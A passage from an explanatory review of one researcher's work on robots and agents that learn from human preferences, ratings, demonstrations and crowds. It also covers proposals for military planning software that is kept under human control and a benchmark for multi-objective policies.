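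Robots have since become much better at handling cloth. The American company Sunday says that in autumn 2026 its robot Memo folded 1,860 items in 20 homes it had never seen before, and worked without remote operation for 99.8% of the task time (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). *Autonomously Unweaving Multiple Cables Using Visual Feedback* (2025) reports 84% success at separating several interwoven cables with one arm.

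### Comparing runs that never happened

Novoseller also returned to learning from preferences in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023). DPS requires the robot to carry out two runs before a person can say which is better. In the 2023 method, the robot instead predicts the runs, using a learned model of where its actions lead. DPS also learned such a model, but only in environments small enough to list every state. Yi Liu and Gaurav Datta were at Berkeley, while Novoseller had moved to ARL and Brown to the University of Utah by the time the paper appeared.

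Their method, MoP-RL, starts by letting the robot explore. A neural network called a dynamics model learns from this data to predict how each action changes the state. To plan, the robot generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and scores them with its current estimate of what the person wants. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process.

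The early sequences are varied and often poor, and the later ones are better. MoP-RL saves some from every stage and picks the pairs that should be most informative to compare. The person then compares two predicted runs, which is safer because they can reject a bad run without the robot carrying it out.

The robot can also use the model to turn a few demonstrations into comparisons without asking anyone. It imitates the demonstrations inside the model with increasing amounts of random noise and treats the noisier runs as worse. Later, at ARL, Novoseller used demonstrations to infer preferences in Minecraft.

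Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a leading preference-based method that doesn't learn a dynamics model. In a simple maze, both received 60 answers. PEBBLE needed 200 training runs to succeed every time, while MoP-RL needed 30, or 18 with two demonstrations. In a simulation of a robot arm scratching a person's itch, MoP-RL did better after 8 training runs than PEBBLE did after 100.

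These figures exclude the exploration beforehand. In the maze, MoP-RL used 1,000 runs to learn its dynamics model and PEBBLE used 150 to prepare, bringing the totals to 1,030 and 350. PEBBLE therefore needs fewer runs for a single user. MoP-RL can need fewer when several people use the same robot, because its dynamics model doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and can be reused. It would need fewer runs in total from the fourth user onwards if PEBBLE had to start afresh for each person, or from the sixth if PEBBLE could reuse its preparation too.

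When the robot saw the maze only as an image, MoP-RL succeeded in 25% of attempts, or 69% with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded. But both methods needed 1,000 answers, twenty times the limit of 50 questions that Novoseller had cited in her thesis. In all the experiments, the answers came from a program instead of a person. The program never made a mistake, and it skipped pairs that were nearly equal. The paper therefore shows that the robot can learn from predicted runs, but it doesn't show whether people can judge those runs reliably.

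## Army Research Laboratory: ratings, crowds and command decisions

In 2022 Novoseller and four colleagues entered the MineRL BASALT competition, a contest for programs that play Minecraft. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, trap two animals of the same kind in a pen, and build a village house. None came with a reward function, because it is hard to write down what makes a good waterfall. Instead, human judges watched videos of two programs and said which had done the task better, and the organisers turned these answers into scores.

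Her team, KAIROS, included Nicholas Waytowich, Vinicius Goecks and Josh Miller from ARL, along with the roboticist David Watkins. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes their entry. The program imitated human demonstrations while people compared videos of its attempts, and it learned a reward function from their answers. It came ninth of the eleven teams on the leaderboard, with an average score of −0.36. A simple program that only copied the demonstrations scored −0.32, the winner scored 0.73, and two expert human players scored above 2. The winning team wrote scripts by hand for the parts of each task that a person could describe.

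KAIROS won a research prize even though it did no better overall than plain copying. The organisers explain that it had followed the intent of the competition, which was to learn from human feedback.

### Preferences without questions

The team's next method, *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023), uses human demonstrations in three ways, without asking people to compare anything. The demonstrations train a network that compresses each game image into a short list of numbers, which leaves the learner less to process. They also go into the learner's training data, so it can learn from good play long before it can produce any. Finally, the algorithm pairs pieces of demonstration with pieces of its own play, records a preference for the demonstration every time, and fits a reward function to these preferences.

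The test task was to collect up to four logs by chopping trees, always from the same starting point. The team recorded 25 demonstrations and disabled the buttons that the task didn't need. DIP-RL and two other learners, SQIL and SAC, then trained for 800,000 steps each. SQIL gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step of its own a reward of 0. SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, received the game's true reward of one point per log.

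DIP-RL collected all four logs in at least one attempt, matching the human players. But a maximum over a training run can come from one lucky attempt, so the average is more informative. DIP-RL averaged about two and a half times as many logs as SAC, while SQIL averaged 13.8% more than DIP-RL. The demonstrations helped, but the inferred preferences did not beat SQIL's much cruder labels. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that learning was unstable because the reward function kept changing. The rule that the demonstration is always preferred also becomes wrong once the agent plays as well as a person.

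### Grading one behaviour at a time

Because comparisons are relative, they are least helpful early in training, when every attempt is bad. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses people's ratings of individual clips on an ordered scale, such as bad, neutral or good. Devin White, Mingkang Wu and Yongcan Cao of the University of Texas at San Antonio wrote the paper with Novoseller, Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern of ARL. It appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2024.

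A neural network estimates the reward for each step, and the method adds these estimates to get a total for each clip. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and divides this scale into one range per category. It sets the boundaries by how many clips the person put in each category, so a strict owner and a generous one get different boundaries. If the owner of the vacuum robot has rated three clips bad, four neutral and three good, the lower boundary falls halfway between the third and fourth lowest totals, and the upper one halfway between the seventh and eighth.

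If category *i* covers the range from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, the probability that a person puts a clip with the rescaled total R in that category is

Q(i) = exp(−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R − bⱼ)(R − bⱼ₊₁)),

where a larger k means less noise in the answers. The product (R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁) is negative only when R lies inside the range, which makes that category the likeliest. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7 and k = 30, a run with R = 0.65 has a 74% chance of a "neutral" and a 26% chance of a "good".

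The loss for each clip is −ln Q(c), where c is the category the person chose. For this run it is 0.30 if the owner says "neutral" and 1.35 if she says "good". Training adjusts the reward network to make the sum of these losses as small as possible, so an answer of "good" raises the run's estimated total.

Twenty people with no experience of the tasks spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. Seven taught a simulated cheetah to run, seven taught a swimmer to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and the ratings had only two categories.

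On average, ratings worked about as well as comparisons or better, and the two methods gave similar results for the cheetah. One person's ratings produced a cheetah that scored below −10, while most of the others ended above 20. Ratings had a consistent advantage among the three best participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because White and colleagues picked out the best results afterwards. Both methods produced backflips, and the team thought the best one from ratings looked more like what they wanted.

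The methods differed most clearly in speed, with participants giving about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than 9 comparisons. A rating with two categories carries at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison, so the gain came from answering more often. Participants also found ratings less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

More categories can carry more information, but only if people use them consistently. When one of the researchers rated cheetah clips, three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. When a program gave the ratings, extra categories helped a two-legged walker and hurt a four-legged one.

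### Do categories solve the problem with scores?

In her thesis, Novoseller had argued that people's scores drift, while someone comparing two runs judges both by the same standard. The exoskeleton algorithm ROIAL had already used categories alongside comparisons, but the rating method uses no comparisons.

With two categories and a boundary at b, the rating formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − b))).

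This has the same form as the formula for comparing two exoskeleton gaits, with the boundary in place of the second gait. In the model, a rating is a comparison between a run and a standard that the person remembers, so the rating can change if the standard does.

Coarse categories reduce this problem but don't remove it. An owner who once gave a run nine out of ten and now gives it seven would probably call it good both times. But a run near a boundary can change category, and the method would treat that change as information about the run because it applies the same boundaries to all the answers. White and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness and wandering attention may make ratings inconsistent, and they leave measuring this to later work. Their half-hour sessions were also too short to show a drift over weeks.

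For short clips, the speed of ratings seems to make up for any reliability they lose. That advantage wouldn't carry over to the exoskeleton, where the user has to walk in each new gait anyway and can compare it with the last one with almost no extra effort. Ratings also can't show which of two good runs is better. White and colleagues therefore propose starting with ratings to get a rough overall picture, then refining it with comparisons.

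A later method, presented in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also uses the ratings to train the policy directly. It is based on the idea that a good policy should differ more from badly rated clips than from well rated ones.

### Learning from a crowd

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) learns from several people's answers and estimates how reliable each person is, without access to the right answers. Most preference-based methods treat such answers as if one person had given them all. David Chhan, the first author, also works at ARL.

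Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal compare the same pairs of runs and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, Ann and Ben agree on 74% of the pairs, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. An algorithm that knows only these three figures can work out how often each person is right. Subtracting the share of disagreements from the share of agreements gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Each of these is the product of two people's reliabilities, where someone who is right with probability p has reliability 2p − 1. Ann's reliability is therefore

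√(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8,

which means that she is right 90% of the time. The same figures would also fit three people who are usually wrong, so the method has to assume that most people are right more often than not.

Crowd-PrefRL does something similar for a whole crowd with the Spectral Meta-Learner, which Fabio Parisi and colleagues published in 2014. This method computes a covariance matrix, a table of how each person's answers vary with everyone else's. The matrix's leading eigenvector, which captures the main pattern of agreement, gives each person a weight vᵢ. If fᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which run person *i* prefers, the crowd's answer is the sign of Σ vᵢfᵢ. The learner then fits its reward function to these answers.

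The team simulated 100 crowds of 7 people, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. Most of the simulated people answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points, and it beat the best individual in nearly all of them. Its advantage over the majority vote was larger when people differed more in reliability, as one would expect, because a majority vote counts unreliable people as much as reliable ones.

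A few percentage points of accuracy can matter because the learner uses the answers repeatedly. For one crowd of 15, the weighted vote was about four points more accurate, and the learner performed better with it in all three simulated movement tasks. In two of them, the learner did almost as well as with perfect answers. The benefit was small for another crowd, where the two votes were about equally accurate.

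The crowds were simulated, and everyone in them had to answer every question. Real people may also make the same mistakes. If most of them overlook the same broken vase, the method will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Disagreement or error?

Chhan and colleagues also suggest that the weights can reveal a minority with different goals. Someone who guesses at random agrees with any other person about half the time, so their weight is near zero. A negative weight means a person disagrees with the crowd more often than chance would explain, which carelessness alone wouldn't cause.

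To test this, the team simulated 11 people who wanted a hopping robot to move forward quickly and four who wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, runs that did better on one goal tended to do slightly worse on the other, and a weight of about zero separated the two groups. In a crowd of 150 with a minority of 40, a clustering method that didn't need the number of groups in advance found both groups. Weighted voting within each group then gave almost perfect answers.

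After 100,000 steps, the robot's better runs were good for both goals, so everyone gave similar answers and the weights no longer showed separate groups. A crowd can therefore look united even when its members have different goals, if they are never asked to choose between those goals.

The experiment therefore shows that the method can distinguish consistent disagreement from random error when goals conflict. It would have more trouble with a minority whose goal was unrelated to the majority's. Those people would agree with the majority about half the time, so their weights would look like those of random guessers, even if they agreed closely with one another.

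A different opinion and a consistent mistake can also produce the same weights. A person who misreads the instructions and always picks the slower run gives the same answers as one who prefers slow runs. Parisi and colleagues had used this kind of pattern to detect cartels, small groups trying to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues reinterpret it as a sign of minority viewpoints. To find out which reading is right, someone would have to ask the people what they were trying to achieve.

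### Proposals for military command

Command and control is the military term for making decisions, giving orders and monitoring how troops carry them out. Novoseller co-wrote two papers on the subject for a NATO symposium in Koblenz in April 2024. Both are proposals and report no experiments.

McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, argue that the Army's step-by-step planning will be too slow for future wars. They imagine software that generates and compares detailed plans almost instantly and updates them as a battle develops. Officers could state a goal, forbid certain actions, correct a route, or highlight part of a plan and say "good", "bad" or "fix that". The paper illustrates these ideas with accounts by fictional soldiers.

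McDowell and colleagues propose a partnership between people and software, rather than software that only assists today's staff or replaces them. People would contribute military experience and common sense, deal with ethical dilemmas and choose the final plan. They would also control when the system learns and from which events, because some interactions could teach it bad behaviour. The researchers expect people's tasks to change as the software improves, but think changing missions will continue to require human involvement.

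In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), joint first authors Anna Madison, Novoseller and Goecks and their colleagues set out the research that this would require. They acknowledge that existing methods rarely combine several kinds of feedback or learn from many people during training. It is unclear how a system should handle conflicting advice or make sure that critical information from a minority gets through. Poor explanations could lead officers to trust a plan too much or too little, and current ways of estimating uncertainty break down in complex situations. The researchers expect smaller applications within five years and more advanced systems by 2040.

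Crowd-PrefRL addresses part of this agenda, but it requires every person to answer every question, and Madison and colleagues criticise methods with that requirement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the use of force must remain a human decision and that autonomous systems can be unpredictable, according to *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Novoseller did not co-write. The Red Cross's argument is about autonomous weapons, but the paper extends the concern to planning software. Officers could end up merely supervising the software's output, without understanding it well enough to intervene. The paper also cites the principle that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, is not meaningful human control.

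As safeguards, the software in the 2024 papers would explain its plans, show how uncertain its predictions are, and leave the final choice to a person. But that choice is a weak safeguard if the same software writes the options and estimates their chances of success. In one of the fictional accounts, a major comes under attack and receives three plans ranked by expected success. The major studies the top two, questions the software about them, and soon orders one. The major has no independent way to check the estimates in the story.

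The technology is also unfinished. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a system for generating and evaluating tactical plans, reports that simulating the plans' outcomes in real time or near real time is feasible. Generating the plans with reinforcement learning was difficult and slow, but adding imitation learning looked promising.

### One policy for many priorities

McDowell and colleagues also wanted officers to be able to change how much weight a plan gives to each goal. Similarly, the vacuum robot's owner may want quiet on weekdays and a thorough clean at the weekend. A single policy that takes the priorities as an input can adapt to these changes without retraining, so a programmer doesn't have to train a separate policy for each set of priorities.

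*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) presents a set of tests for such policies. The paper lists Novoseller and Benjamin Files at ARL, and the other authors at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Southern California.

The policy manages an imaginary city with resources, such as water and labour, and demands, such as food banks. At each step it can add or remove one unit of production for one demand. The user gives each goal a weight, and the weights add up to one. Of the 19 problems, some have up to five goals, some give no reward until production passes a threshold, and the largest have 100 resources and 100 demands.

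The standard measure, hypervolume, shows how much of the space of possible outcomes a policy's solutions match or beat. A policy can score well on it with a few excellent solutions and many poor ones, so Jiang and colleagues add two more measures:

- **Proportion of non-dominated solutions.** A solution is dominated if another one is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. This measure gives the share of a policy's solutions that none of its other solutions dominate.
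- **Ordering score.** The test gradually raises the weight on one goal and checks whether the result for that goal improves. The score is a rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The team compared four methods on the 16 smaller problems. Pareto Set Learning, an existing method, had the best hypervolume on most of them, while the team's own method usually had a larger share of non-dominated solutions. On three problems with five goals, only 16%, 9% and 22% of Pareto Set Learning's solutions were non-dominated. For most priorities a user might set on those problems, the plan it produced was therefore no better on any goal than another of its own plans.

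On the three largest problems, the team replaced the policy's ordinary neural network with one that represents the links between resources and demands. The better version achieved 3.5 to 4.3 times the hypervolume, but its ordering score fell from 0.82–0.87 to 0.54–0.70. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 0.5 means no relationship, so at 0.54 the policy barely responded to the user's priorities.

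That would be a serious fault in practice. Stating priorities as weights requires the kind of numbers that Novoseller warned against in her thesis, since few people know whether they value quiet at 0.3 or 0.4. They can still raise a weight and look at the result, but this only works if raising it reliably gives them more of what they asked for. The experiments used randomly drawn and evenly spaced weights, so they don't show how well real users would manage.
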